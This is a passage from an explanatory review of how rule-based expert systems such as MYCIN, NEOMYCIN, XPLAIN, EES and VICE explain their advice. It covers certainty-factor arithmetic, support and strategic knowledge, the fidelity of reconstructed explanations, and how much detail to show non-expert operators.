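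For some questions, the program could also summarise what a group of rules had in common, which gives a better overview than listing each rule separately. When asked how it identifies *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it summarised five rules by answering that they generally use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape of the organism, and that the last two tend to appear together.

The program could also handle some mistaken questions. If a physician asked why it had not concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, when in fact it had, it would explain how it had reached that conclusion.

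The program also could not handle some other simple requests. To find out whether two organisms had the same identity, a physician had to ask about each one and compare the answers. Physicians also had to use the program's own labels, such as ORGANISM-1, when asking about a case.

### The arithmetic behind a conclusion

The answers described so far include certainty factors, but a rule's certainty factor is not the certainty of its conclusion in a particular case. The program makes two calculations to get that certainty.

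MYCIN first finds the certainty of the rule's premise. If any condition has a certainty of 0.2 or less, the rule fails. Otherwise, the premise is as certain as its weakest condition. This number is the TALLY that appears in the LISP version of RULE009. MYCIN then multiplies the TALLY by the rule's certainty factor.

For RULE037, suppose that the physician is certain that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. These three conditions have a certainty of 1. The remaining condition, that the organism is facultative, has a certainty of 0.8:

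- TALLY = min(1, 1, 0.8, 1) = 0.8
- Certainty of the conclusion = 0.8 × 0.8 = **0.64**

The physician who typed WHY saw "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". The phrase describes how strong the conclusion would be if every condition were certain. MYCIN chose the wording from the rule's certainty factor: "strongly suggestive" for 0.8 or more, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below 0.4. The actual result of 0.64 is only "suggestive" on this scale.

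To work this out from the WHY answer, the physician would have to notice that one of the "established" facts might be uncertain, use HOW to find its certainty, know that only the weakest condition's certainty counts, and do the multiplication. The word "established" doesn't help, since a condition like this one needs a certainty only slightly above 0.2 to be called that.

The TEIRESIAS chapter contains a nearly identical dialogue in which a different rule provides evidence of strength 0.2 *against* the organism being facultative, so the certainty of that condition falls to 0.6. RULE037 would then give only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, but the WHY answer is word for word the same and doesn't show the change.

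MYCIN did report the calculated result if the user asked for it later. In the 1978 consultation, RULE545 gave a certainty factor of 0.75 for *E. coli*. One of its conditions, that the infection was bacterial, had a certainty of 0.98. When the user asked afterwards why MYCIN had decided to treat *E. coli*, the answer gave 0.74 for this rule (0.98 × 0.75, rounded). The answer that the user had seen while deciding how to respond to the question did not include this result.

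#### Combining several rules

Several rules often support the same conclusion. If two rules give it positive certainties *x* and *y*, the program combines these as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). For example, 0.64 from RULE037 and 0.5 from another rule give 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

MYCIN originally kept separate totals of the evidence for and against a conclusion and subtracted the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led to incorrect inferences. For example, eight or nine rules might bring the evidence for a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which in this example gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

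A physician reading the rules one at a time could not have anticipated the original problem. Each rule was sensible and accurately translated, but the fault was in how the program combined the rules, which no rule described.

#### What the number means

Even a physician who did the arithmetic could misunderstand the result, because the certainty factor in most rules combines how likely something is with how much it matters. Only in some rules does it come from published statistics. For example, rules give extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in a patient with burns because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. The extra weight ensures that the program considers *Pseudomonas*, although other organisms can also infect burns.

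The physician in the 1978 consultation read only that serious burns were "suggestive evidence (.5)" for *Pseudomonas*. The phrase doesn't show that such a number may reflect the danger of missing an organism as well as the chance that it is present. Combining the two may be sound medicine, but a physician who took the number as a pure estimate of likelihood might reject it as too high, or believe it and overestimate how common the organism is.

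### EMYCIN and commercial shells

The explanation facility worked with whatever rules, fragments of English and history it was given, so it did not depend on medicine. The developers included it almost unchanged in EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical rules, to which other teams could add rules on a different subject. Such programs are called expert system shells. The University of Texas at Austin's *Explanation*, a short teaching page on EMYCIN, describes the basic method as answering "why" with the rules that led to a conclusion, and "why not" with the first false clause in each rule that could have led to it.

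Tong reports in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial shells had adopted this kind of explanation by 1990. They could explain why the system was asking a question, how it had reached a conclusion, and what a particular rule or variable was. According to Purdue University's *Certainty Factors*, most expert systems with numerical certainty factors also based them on MYCIN's, though the scale might differ, running from -100 to 100, for example.

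To explain their rules, most of the shells used canned text, which someone had written in advance and attached to each rule or variable, whereas MYCIN assembled its English from fragments. Canned text can read more naturally, but it loses the automatic link between the rule and its explanation.

Tong's own system shows that the method doesn't guarantee plain language. It explained the output of a machine translation program to the people who wrote the program's grammar rules, to linguists, and to translators who had to edit the results. When a user asked about the word "activate" in a sentence translated from English into Malay, the system gave answers such as "Rule PCL-NP absorbs a following NP into a PARTCL." The grammar writer who named the rule would understand this, but a translator deciding whether to change a word would learn little from it. MYCIN had an advantage because its rules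 were about organisms and infections, which its users already knew how to discuss.

### Failures that the developers recorded

In 1979 and 1980, MYCIN's developers held a series of seminars on questions that the program had answered badly. Some answers were inadequate because the program did not contain the reasons why its rules were true, a gap that Clancey later analysed. Others were inadequate because the program had misinterpreted the question.

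The question answerer misunderstood some questions because it kept no record of the conversation. The WHY and HOW commands kept track of the user's place in the chain of reasoning, but each typed question had to be complete in itself. After asking how MYCIN had identified Organism-1, a physician could not follow up with "And the other one?"

The developers also found that simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what patient information was available and the discussion so far. For example, a physician who asked "Why?" might mean "Why are you asking this now?" or "Why are you asking this and not something else?" MYCIN always interpreted it as "Which goal and rule need this answer?" The program restated the question to show how it had interpreted it, but a physician who had meant something else still could not get an answer.

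According to the TEIRESIAS chapter, MYCIN also had a serious gap in explaining how it chose drugs. Some of the selection used rules, but much of the code for covering all the likely organisms with as few drugs and side effects as possible was complex LISP that WHY and HOW could not explain. A physician could therefore question the diagnosis in detail, but not much of the reasoning behind the prescription.

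By 1978, the developers had partly filled this gap with a separate feature. Physicians could propose a treatment for MYCIN to compare with its own, or reject a drug and see the next best choice. In the recorded consultation, the user rejected ampicillin, and MYCIN replaced it with penicillin, keeping the gentamicin it had already recommended. It rated the two treatments as equivalent and showed how it ranked each drug against each organism. It did not explain why gentamicin, which was in both treatments, was only its third choice against two of the four organisms.

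## Adding the reasons and the strategy behind the rules

An explanation can report a program's rules accurately without helping the user understand the reasons for them. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, and the user typed WHY three times. The program replied that the answer would help to establish whether the patient was immunosuppressed, that this would help to establish whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and that steroids were evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria. All three replies were accurate, but none explained that steroids count as evidence because they weaken the body's control over bacteria that normally live in it.

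Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, uses this consultation to analyse what MYCIN's rules leave out. He had built GUIDON, a program that used the rules to teach medical students, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. He sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds:

- **Support knowledge** is the reason why a rule is sound, such as the effect of steroids on the body.
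- **Strategic knowledge** is the plan for deciding which goals and hypotheses to pursue first.
- **Structural knowledge** is the way the subject is classified, for example into common and unusual causes of meningitis. A general plan such as "consider common causes first" needs this classification before a program can apply it to a particular disease.

A justification explanation draws on support knowledge, and a strategy explanation draws on the other two.

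### A rule without its reason

One of MYCIN's rules is "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic. Clancey fills in the steps between the patient's age and the advice:

1. The drug builds up in growing bones.
2. This permanently discolours the teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. The physician should therefore avoid the drug.

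MYCIN does not store these steps because it can apply the rule without them. But a physician who knows them also knows when to break the rule. Clancey points out that a young patient might die of the infection but would not die from tetracycline. A physician who sees only the rule cannot tell whether it forbids the drug because it is dangerous or because it is disfiguring.

Clancey found that many of MYCIN's rules rest on a definition, on the identifying properties of a type of organism, or on common knowledge, such as the fact that male patients are not pregnant. Stating that basis is enough to explain these rules. Rules based on causes are harder to explain because each causal step depends on further steps. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon involve chemical bonding theory.

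Clancey proposes explaining a rule by relating it to a more general idea that the reader already knows. For example, one MYCIN rule is a table that gives certainty factors for four types of meningitis across five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid. An expert summarised it by saying that a value below 40 suggests a viral infection, while a value above 100 suggests a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous infection. More generally, the expert associated low values with short-term illness and high values with severe or long-lasting illness. Both generalisations rest on the principle that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. A physician can remember this principle and use it to judge an unusual case, which is hard to do with a table of numbers.

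Clancey describes a small program, built to try out the idea, that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. It explained the link between alcoholism and one type of bacteria by stating that alcoholism weakens the patient's defences and lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. The reader still had to know that these bacteria normally live in the mouth and throat, and that they can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

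### A strategy hidden in the order of the clauses

The MYCIN rule about alcoholism has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five clauses hold, there is weak evidence for two types of bacteria. The order of the clauses makes no logical difference, but it determines what MYCIN investigates first. The program establishes that the patient has meningitis before it identifies the type, and identifies the type before it looks for particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy, but the program has no record of it, so it can only explain why it considers meningitis first by citing the order of the clauses.

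The rule's author included condition 4, that the patient is over 17, for yet another reason, which was to keep the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Being over 17 is not evidence for either type of bacteria, but a trace explanation displays it just like the other conditions, so a physician could easily mistake it for a medical finding. The condition also assumes that younger patients don't drink heavily, which may be false. If a 16-year-old patient does, this rule fails before the program reaches the question about alcohol, and the trace shows only that the patient was too young.

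In other places, the order has no meaning. When several rules bear on the same goal, MYCIN tries them in order of their numbers, which reflect when the developers entered them. In one consultation, it asked in turn about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, hospital-acquired infection, two diseases of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. These questions followed no line of reasoning, though a physician might look for one.

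### Which questions a trace can answer

Applied to the questions an operator might ask, Clancey's analysis gives a mixed result:

| The operator's question | What a trace can offer |
|---|---|
| Which facts led to this advice? | A full answer |
| Why did the system not reach the conclusion I expected? | The condition that failed, but not whether that condition is evidence or a convenience |
| Why is the system asking me this? | The rule and goal that need the answer |
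| Why is it asking this before that? | The order of the clauses or rules, but not the reason for it |
| Why does this fact support that conclusion? | Nothing beyond the rule itself |
| Is this case an exception to the rule? | Nothing, unless the operator already knows the reason for the rule |

How much the gaps matter depends on the reader. An experienced physician probably knows why young children should not take tetracycline and needs only a reminder of the rule. Clancey was concerned with students, who have to learn the reasons. In the earlier technical report on which the chapter draws, he argued that most teaching problems also arise when a system explains itself to inexperienced users.

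There is some direct evidence that medical users ask for reasons. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes an informal trial from the spring of 1979 with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. Medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout tried to answer. Their questions fell into three groups:

- Some were about the program's methods, such as how it calculated a target amount of the drug.
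- Others asked for a justification. One user wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was due to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.
- The rest were about what the program's own questions meant. Asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, one user wondered how to answer for a patient whose kidney function was abnormal but steady.

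The program could already answer questions about its methods by translating its code into English, but it could not justify those methods or clear up misunderstandings. Swartout did not formally analyse the recordings, so we don't know how often each type of question came up. Misunderstandings matter because a user who misunderstands one of the program's questions may enter a false fact, which the program would then repeat in its explanations.

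### NEOMYCIN's separate strategy rules

MYCIN could represent strategy through meta-rules, which Davis had added to guide the order in which it used other rules. One meta-rule, for pelvic abscesses, favoured trying rules that mention one family of bacteria before rules that mention another. Clancey objected that this meta-rule leaves out the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first. If every type of infection had its own meta-rule, the program could report each ordering but not the principle they share.

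Clancey and Letsinger therefore reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN. It stores the strategy as general rules that do not mention particular diseases, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." A separate classification of diseases specifies which causes are unusual. Suppose that the program is considering bacterial meningitis:

1. The strategy rule for common causes comes first, followed by the rule for unusual causes.
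2. The program looks up the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis and adds them to its list of hypotheses. They include a large group called gram-negative rods.
3. It finds that a low white blood cell count would be relevant to this group.
4. Before asking about the blood count, it asks whether the patient is a compromised host, because a physician would normally start with the broader question.

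This is the question that MYCIN explained poorly at the start of this section. NEOMYCIN has the knowledge to explain it better, and its answer might read (the wording is invented), "The program has considered the common causes of bacterial meningitis and is now checking the unusual ones, several of which are more likely in a patient with weak defences." A physician can see from this how far the diagnosis has progressed. A physician who still suspects one of the common causes then has a reason to go back and check it.

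Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy was still hidden, because the program did not always store the reason for the order of its strategy rules. Sometimes there was no reason to store, since Clancey had no theory of which order was best. He also compared NEOMYCIN with several other programs and found that none of them represented support knowledge. A program can therefore explain its plan well and still be unable to explain why tetracycline is bad for children.

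### How XPLAIN derives a program and its reasons together

Swartout supplied the missing reasons by having a computer write the advice program and record how it did so. He tested this system, XPLAIN, by using it to rewrite major parts of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. The original was by Pauker, Silverman and Gorry, whose 1973 essay had called for programs that explain themselves.

Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the gap between a helpful dose and a poisonous one is small. Too much increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. High blood calcium also increases automaticity, so a patient with high calcium needs less digitalis.

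The old program contained the instruction to reduce the dose but not the reason. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares this to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for. XPLAIN records the reason in these steps:

1. **A person writes the domain model.** This contains facts about the subject, mostly causes and effects. For example, high calcium, low potassium and increased digitalis all increase automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation. The model marks this outcome as dangerous but includes no instructions for preventing it.
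2. **A person writes the domain principles.** These are general methods for getting something done. One of them covers any drug and any finding about a patient: if the finding can cause a danger that the drug can also cause, reduce the dose when the finding is present.
3. **The automatic programmer breaks down the main goal.** It starts from "administer digitalis", and one of the smaller goals it produces is "anticipate toxicity". It then looks for a principle that achieves this goal, and finds the one about drugs and findings.
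4. **It matches the principle against the model.** Both high calcium and low potassium fit. The programmer also checks that each finding's effect adds to that of the drug. It then writes a specific instruction for each finding, such as "if calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis".
5. **It continues until only basic operations are left**, such as multiplication. The result is a working advice program, together with a tree that links every instruction to the goal and principle behind it. Swartout calls this tree the refinement structure.

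When a physician asks why the program needs a piece of information, the explanation facility finds the current instruction in the tree. It states the goal above that instruction, translates the matching causes and effects into English, and then states the instruction. It can also leave out steps that only serve the computer's record-keeping, because the principles label them as such.

The calcium question shows the improvement. These are paraphrases of the answers to "why?" when each program asks for the patient's calcium level:

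| Old Digitalis Therapy Advisor | Program written by XPLAIN |
|---|---|
| The main goal is to begin therapy. One step is to check sensitivities, and the program is now checking sensitivity due to calcium. | The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. High calcium also increases automaticity, so if calcium is high the system will reduce the dose, as it does for low potassium. |

The second answer is short because the user had just asked the same question about potassium. The potassium answer had described the whole chain of causes up to ventricular fibrillation, so the program mentioned the similarity instead of repeating the chain.

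With the new answer, a physician can compare the program's reasoning with his or her own medical knowledge, but the answer covers only part of what the physician might want to question. In one of Swartout's examples, the program multiplies a dose by 0.8 because of high calcium, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20. The causal links in the model have no numbers, and the developer has to supply any constants XPLAIN needs. The physician can therefore find out why high calcium calls for less digitalis, but not why the factor is 0.8.

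The program also could not explain how much its advice mattered. Swartout gives the example of a digitalis dose due at two in the morning. The drug acts for so long that a few hours' delay makes little difference, and most physicians would rather let the patient sleep. Swartout thought the program should mention this.

Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake in the old program. It had assumed that myxedema, a thyroid disease, makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and it cut the dose by about a third. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the new model, it failed the check that its effect adds to the others. He then found in the medical literature that the disease instead slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The old program's explanation of this step matched the code but did not reveal the problem. However, Swartout found the error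 as the developer, while building the system, so this does not show that a physician reading a justification would have noticed it.

### What Explainable Expert Systems added

XPLAIN led to a larger project called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore argue that expert systems give poor explanations and are difficult to maintain because developers do not record the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design.

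The project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems* (Paris), illustrates this with a program that suggests improvements to LISP code. A conventional system might contain the rule "replace SETQ with SETF", two commands that store a value. EES instead derives this recommendation from the general goal of making code easier to maintain and the fact that SETF works in more situations than SETQ, which it can then give as its reason. Paris acknowledges that some programmers will not agree that the change makes code easier to maintain, and argues that seeing the reason is critical in such cases. Without it, they would have to guess what the program was trying to achieve and would have no specific claim to reject.

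When EES had no method for achieving a goal, it could also rephrase the goal, for example by splitting it into smaller goals that together covered the original. It recorded these changes too, so it could explain how a general principle had led to a particular action.

The other major addition was conversation. MYCIN's question answerer had treated each typed question separately. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that plans each explanation and keeps the plan, including its purpose and any assumptions about the user. If the user does not understand, the system can use the plan to work out what needs clarifying. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) gives an example of this from the LISP program, whose explanation of SETF uses the term "generalized variable". The term is not in the system's record of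 what the user knows, so the system adds a definition.

Developers also used EES to build systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for helping physicians treat patients in cardiac intensive care. According to Moore and Paris, the developers could reuse many of the methods for constructing explanations across subjects.

### Building the explanation separately

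XPLAIN and EES draw both the advice and its explanation from the same body of knowledge. Wick and Thompson (1989) proposed separating the two. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information the system did not use, which makes producing one a complex problem in its own right. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) developed this into a method in which a second problem-solving process constructs an argument for the expert system's conclusion. They also argued that existing explanation facilities offered little more than a trace, and so suited the engineers who maintain a system far better than its users.

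In the pump system from the first section, the trace works from the readings towards the bearing. A reconstructed explanation could instead start with the conclusion: "The bearing is probably worn. A worn bearing lets the shaft run off-centre, which accounts for both the vibration and the low flow." A technician can grasp this quickly because it is shorter than the trace and follows the order of cause and effect, but it does not describe how the program reached its answer.

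### The dispute over fidelity

Moore and Paris consider this unacceptable. They list fidelity first among their requirements because users can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. They say the explanation facility must produce its text directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems, so they reject canned text.

The way human experts explain themselves offers some support for Wick and Thompson. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. They used causal arguments mainly to make sense of an unusual symptom or to check a diagnosis they had already made. But even if a consultant's explanation is usually a reconstruction, a colleague can ask what the consultant actually looked at. An operator can question a program's reconstructed explanation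 in this way only if the real trace is also available.

In the example of the pump's stuck valve, the trace at least lists the false entry, "valve is open". The reconstructed explanation doesn't mention the valve, because an open valve plays no part in how a worn bearing affects a pump. The technician would find this explanation clearer but would be less likely to notice the mistake.

A reconstruction could also include a fact that played no part in the advice. Suppose it added that the bearing was past its recommended service life, which the rules never check. The technician might then think the system had considered the bearing's age. If the maintenance record turned out to be wrong, the technician might reject the advice even though it didn't depend on that record.

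On the other hand, a separate explanation could serve as a check. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, suggest using the knowledge collected for explanations to verify the expert system's solutions. If the explanation process found no plausible argument for a conclusion, that would be a useful warning. The check would be weak, however, if the process looked only for support for the conclusion. In the blocked-intake case, it would find that a worn bearing explains the symptoms well.

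Fennel and Johannes take a middle position. They keep the explanation system separate but, unlike Wick and Thompson by their account, do not require it to be able to solve the original problem. They accept an explanation that does not reflect the whole reasoning process, as long as it gives a feeling for the structure of the problem and the strategy used to search for a solution. This standard is looser than it may appear, since an explanation could convey the strategy accurately and still omit the one false fact.

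Even Swartout thought explanations could sometimes be inaccurate. He noted that teachers tell "white lies", simplifying an idea at first and correcting it later. An early version of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed amount if the patient's potassium was below a threshold, while a later version adjusted the dose gradually according to the potassium level. Swartout suggested explaining the later version as if it used a threshold, which is easier to understand, and then describing the gradual adjustment. This may suit a student with time for both explanations, but a physician who stops after the first will expect the wrong dose.

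XPLAIN's justifications accurately describe how each instruction came to be in the program, whereas a trace records what the program did in a particular case. When the finished program advises on a patient, it follows instructions that the automatic programmer wrote earlier and does not consult the causal model. The justifications also don't protect against a false model, because the same error would appear in both the advice and the reason for it.

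Southwick points out that designers need the system's actual reasoning path for debugging, however convoluted it is. For operators, it would be reasonable to show the clear account first, keep the actual trace easy to open, and mark which of the stated facts the system used. The same precautions make sense when a language model rewords a trace, because the model can also drop or add facts.

### What each approach costs

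Developers often leave out support knowledge because they can do without it. Darlington, in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, notes that rules of thumb are much easier to obtain and are sufficient for solving problems. Every approach in this section requires someone to write additional knowledge, and they differ in what happens when the system changes:

| Approach | Additional knowledge | When a rule or fact changes |
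|---|---|---|
| A written reason attached to each rule | One explanation per rule | Someone has to check and rewrite the text |
| Separate strategy rules (NEOMYCIN) | A classification of findings and diseases, and general strategy rules | The strategy can stay the same, but new diseases need a place in the classification |
| Derived programs (XPLAIN and EES) | A domain model, principles and an automatic programmer | The developer edits the model or principles and generates the program again, which updates the reasons too |
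| Reconstructed explanations (Wick and Thompson) | A second body of knowledge for the explanation process | Someone has to keep the two bodies of knowledge consistent |

The easiest way to start is to attach a reason to each rule. Fennel and Johannes recommend writing "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" rules from the beginning, because experts tend to give their reasons in the earliest interviews. Collecting them later can take a lot of work. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to work out what each clause was for. He also warned that organising knowledge in this way could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", which not every physician or engineer will have the patience for.

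XPLAIN requires the most work at the outset. Swartout had planned to write the record of the program's design by hand, because he thought automatic programming would be too difficult. He changed his mind when he realised a computer would need much the same knowledge to explain a program properly as to write it. Most of the effort went into deciding how to represent that knowledge. Even so, the new version of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor still lacked, among other things, the parts that assessed whether the patient was improving.

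This work is most worthwhile when developers can reuse the knowledge. Most of XPLAIN's principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would also work for other drugs, with a new domain model. A plant with one small advice system and stable rules may do better with a carefully written reason beside each rule, as long as someone is responsible for updating the reasons.

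## How much detail to show a non-expert

A system that stores its rules and the reasons behind them can produce far more text than an operator has time to read. A shorter explanation is easier to follow, but it may leave out the part that contains a mistake. Designers therefore have to decide what to show first and how operators can get to the rest.

### The pump trace at three lengths

The pump system could explain the same advice in any of these ways:

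- **Every rule:** "Flow is low and the valve is open, so the pump is underperforming (Rule 1). The pump is underperforming and vibration is high, so the bearing is worn (Rule 2). The bearing is worn, so reduce load and call maintenance (Rule 3)."
- **The decisive step and its cause:** "The bearing is worn, because the pump is underperforming and vibration is high. A worn bearing lets the shaft run off-centre, which shakes the pump and reduces its output."
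- **One line:** "Reduce load and call maintenance, because the bearing is worn."

Which version is best depends on what has gone wrong:

| What is wrong | Every rule | Decisive step and cause | One line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve has stuck half shut | Lists the false entry | Omits the valve | Omits the valve |
| The vibration sensor has worked loose | Lists the false reading | Lists the false reading | Omits the reading |
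| The intake is blocked | Contains only true entries and correctly applied rules | Makes a claim about causes that an experienced technician can question | Names only the bearing |
| Maintenance fitted a new bearing yesterday | Names the bearing | Names the bearing | Names the bearing |

Even the one-line version is useful to a technician who knows about yesterday's repair, because it includes a reason the technician can challenge, which "Reduce load and call maintenance" alone would not.

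The longest version isn't always the most useful. It doesn't reveal the blocked intake, and it helps only if someone reads it. A technician can read three rules in a few seconds, but with thirty, they might have to search for the valve while the process is out of control.

A designer can also improve the short version without adding any rules. "Based on low flow, an open valve and high vibration" is ten words, and it restores both false entries in the table. Listing the readings this way works for a few, but not for a system that uses hundreds.

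### Rating each step by complexity and importance

MYCIN's users could control the length of an answer by adding a number to the WHY command. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) reports that users seldom did this because they had to choose the number themselves. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that chose the level of detail for the user.

Whoever builds the knowledge base rates each concept for complexity and for importance. The user states his or her expertise on a scale from 1 to 10, and the program sets a detail level 2 points higher. To explain a chain of causes, it then takes these steps:

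1. It prints the concepts at both ends of the chain, whatever their ratings.
2. It prints any concept in between whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and the detail level, inclusive. Simpler concepts are probably obvious to this user, and more complex ones are probably too technical.
3. It adds any concept whose importance is at least 2 points above the user's expertise.
4. It closes the gaps. If A leads to B and B leads to C, but B is left out, it states that A leads to C.

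Wallis and Shortliffe's example is a simplified account of how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The glands' hormone raises the level of cyclic AMP, a chemical messenger. The increase stimulates osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. The breakdown releases calcium into the blood, more calcium passes into the urine, and calcium-based stones form.

Cyclic AMP has a complexity of 9, osteoclast activity 8, urinary calcium 7, blood calcium 3 and calcium-based stones 2. Bone breakdown is a little simpler than osteoclast activity. Blood calcium has an importance of 8, while none of the other steps in between scores above 4. The program's choices for two users are:

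| Step between the glands and the stones | Expertise 3 (range 3–5) | Expertise 3, after asking for more detail (range 3–7) | Expertise 6 (range 6–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised cyclic AMP | – | – | – |
| More osteoclast activity | – | – | Printed |
| Bone breakdown | – | Printed | Printed |
| High blood calcium | Printed | Printed | Printed |
| More calcium in the urine | – | Printed | Printed |
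| Calcium-based stones | – | – | – |

The user with an expertise of 3 first learns only that overactive glands raise the calcium in the blood and that this causes stones. If this user asks for more detail, the program raises the upper limit by 2. For the user with an expertise of 6, blood calcium is too simple for the range, but the program keeps it because its importance of 8 is exactly 2 points above the user's expertise.

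For a user with an expertise of 9, the same arithmetic would require blood calcium to have an importance of 11, so it drops out and cyclic AMP is the only step left. The explanation would be that overactive glands raise cyclic AMP, which causes kidney stones. This is true, but it leaves out calcium, which is the main point.

#### Complicated rules and other causes

A complicated rule sometimes connects two simple concepts, so the builder also rates each rule's complexity. The builder can attach a short written justification, which the program prints if the rule is too complex for the user.

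In one example, a rule takes certain pigments in the fluid around a fetus as evidence that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program explains how this breakdown produces the pigments. It then warns that inferring the breakdown from the pigments is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test.

This warning could help a reader reject wrong advice more than any change in the explanation's length. With a similar note for the pump, "A blocked intake can also cause low flow and high vibration", even a newcomer would know what to check. However, the prototype found the other causes by searching its own rules, so it could list only causes someone had entered.

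Wallis and Shortliffe do not report testing their prototype with physicians or students. The prototype also had no English interface, so users had to type their questions in a fixed format.

### User profiles in a power company's expert system

Imatran Voima, a Finnish power company, developed an expert system called VICE (Vibration Cause Expert) to diagnose faults in rotating machinery, such as turbine generators, from their vibration. Huuskonen, who worked on its explanation facility, describes how it answers a question about a conclusion:

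1. VICE divides its reasoning into tasks, such as analysing a machine's history. Whenever a task reaches a conclusion, the program records it in a trace.
2. When the user asks why a particular fault is possible, the program searches the trace for the task responsible.
3. That task supplies a sentence with blanks, which the program fills in from the trace. For example, oil whirl (a vibration caused by the oil film in a bearing) is possible "because there were similar problems in the history".

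One sentence can therefore cover a whole group of rules. Huuskonen considered this a reasonable balance between extreme detail and extreme generality. The main users were vibration experts, who already thought of a diagnosis as a series of analyses, so the tasks matched how they worked. An operator who didn't know what a history analysis involved could read the sentence easily but would have trouble judging it.

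VICE also recorded the context of each explanation, such as the fault, the machine part and the task under discussion. This helped it interpret a short question like "Why?", which MYCIN could interpret in only one way. If the context was incomplete, the program offered a menu, such as a list of machine parts.

Users chose a profile to adjust the level of detail, and the program left out anything that didn't suit it. The developers planned three levels, but maintaining all three greatly increased the work of writing explanations. In practice, they used only the experts' level.

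Four developers and about six experts used VICE during the five years of work on it. They judged the explanations useful, and the developers relied on them to find errors in the system. But nobody evaluated the explanations comprehensively, and this experience doesn't show whether they would have suited plant operators, whom the designers had seen as potential users.

Wallis and Shortliffe's method would avoid some of this work. The program selects from a single chain, so nobody has to write a separate text for each level. But someone still has to rate every concept and keep the ratings consistent as the knowledge base grows.

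### Letting the reader choose with hypertext

VICE showed its explanations as hypertext, so the reader could select a word or phrase to see more about it. This reduces the program's need to estimate how much the reader knows. The three versions of the pump explanation could be combined this way. A technician could start with the one-line version, select "the bearing is worn" to see Rule 2, and then select "the pump is underperforming" to see the readings for flow and the valve.

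*Enhancing explanations in knowledge-based systems with hypertext* (Mao, Benbasat and Dhaliwal, 1996) proposed linking a system's conclusions and explanations to a separate store of deeper knowledge about the subject. In the pump example, the word "bearing" could link to a page on how bearings wear out. This would give newcomers the background they need without slowing down experienced technicians.

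Hypertext also suits people whose knowledge is uneven. Huuskonen cites Wexelblat's argument that users do not fit into fixed categories, since one person may need several levels of explanation in a single session. For example, a technician might need no help with bearings but require a full explanation of the control logic.

The disadvantage is that readers can get lost. Huuskonen reports a test in which twelve people solved nine problems using the roughly 150-page manual for a gas system at CERN. Four people used a paper copy, four used a plain hypertext version, and four used an enhanced version with a search function, links based on the purpose of each part, and links from the control screens. The performance scores were 6.9 for the paper group, 6.8 for the plain hypertext group and 8.2 for the enhanced hypertext group.

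Plain hypertext was no better than paper, and many participants complained of losing their place and not knowing whether something more useful was elsewhere. The search function seemed to help the most. With only four people in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the test used a manual, not explanations of advice. An explanation of a single conclusion should be easier to navigate than a manual if it has only a few layers.

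Operators may also not want to read at all. Huuskonen quotes Paunonen's remark that operators don't traditionally solve problems by reading, and suggests building explanations into the graphical displays they already use.

A technician who finds the one-line explanation convincing has little reason to select the link to the more detailed layer, and so may miss the false valve reading shown there.

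### When the program hides the wrong step

A program that chooses which details to show can be wrong about what the user knows. Wallis and Shortliffe recognised that a single expertise score was crude. They suggested that a program could rate the user separately on different parts of the subject and correct its estimate when the user asked about something it had treated as familiar. They did not include such corrections in their experiments.

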